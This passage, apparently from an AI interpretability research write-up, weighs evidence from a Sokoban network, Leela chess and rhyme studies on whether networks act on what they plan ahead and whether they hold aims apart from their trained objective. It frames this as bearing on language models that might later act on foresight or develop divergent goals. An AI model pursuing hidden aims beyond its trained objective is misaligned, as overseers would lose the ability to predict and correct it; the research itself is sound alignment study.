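The results provide some evidence about whether networks tend to act on what they foresee, but it is mixed. The Sokoban network gives up an easy reward once its plan shows that the reward would block the level. Leela's late layers, however, sometimes override a sacrifice that earlier layers had found, so foresight does not guarantee action. Fairly small changes to Leela's activations or training made it play more of those sacrifices. A language model's current failure to act on something it foresees is therefore not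 reassuring, because the model could likewise start doing so after further training.

We can learn very little about aims from game networks. When Leela gives up a queen to win, it does what its training rewarded. The closest thing to a mismatch with the trained objective is in the Sokoban network, whose internal measure of a good push leaves out the small penalty for each step, but that is far from a separate goal. The rhyme studies don't bear on aims either, because the models were prompted to rhyme. Evidence of an aim would have to come from cases where the trained objective and some other objective lead to different choices, such as a blue door next to a red wall.
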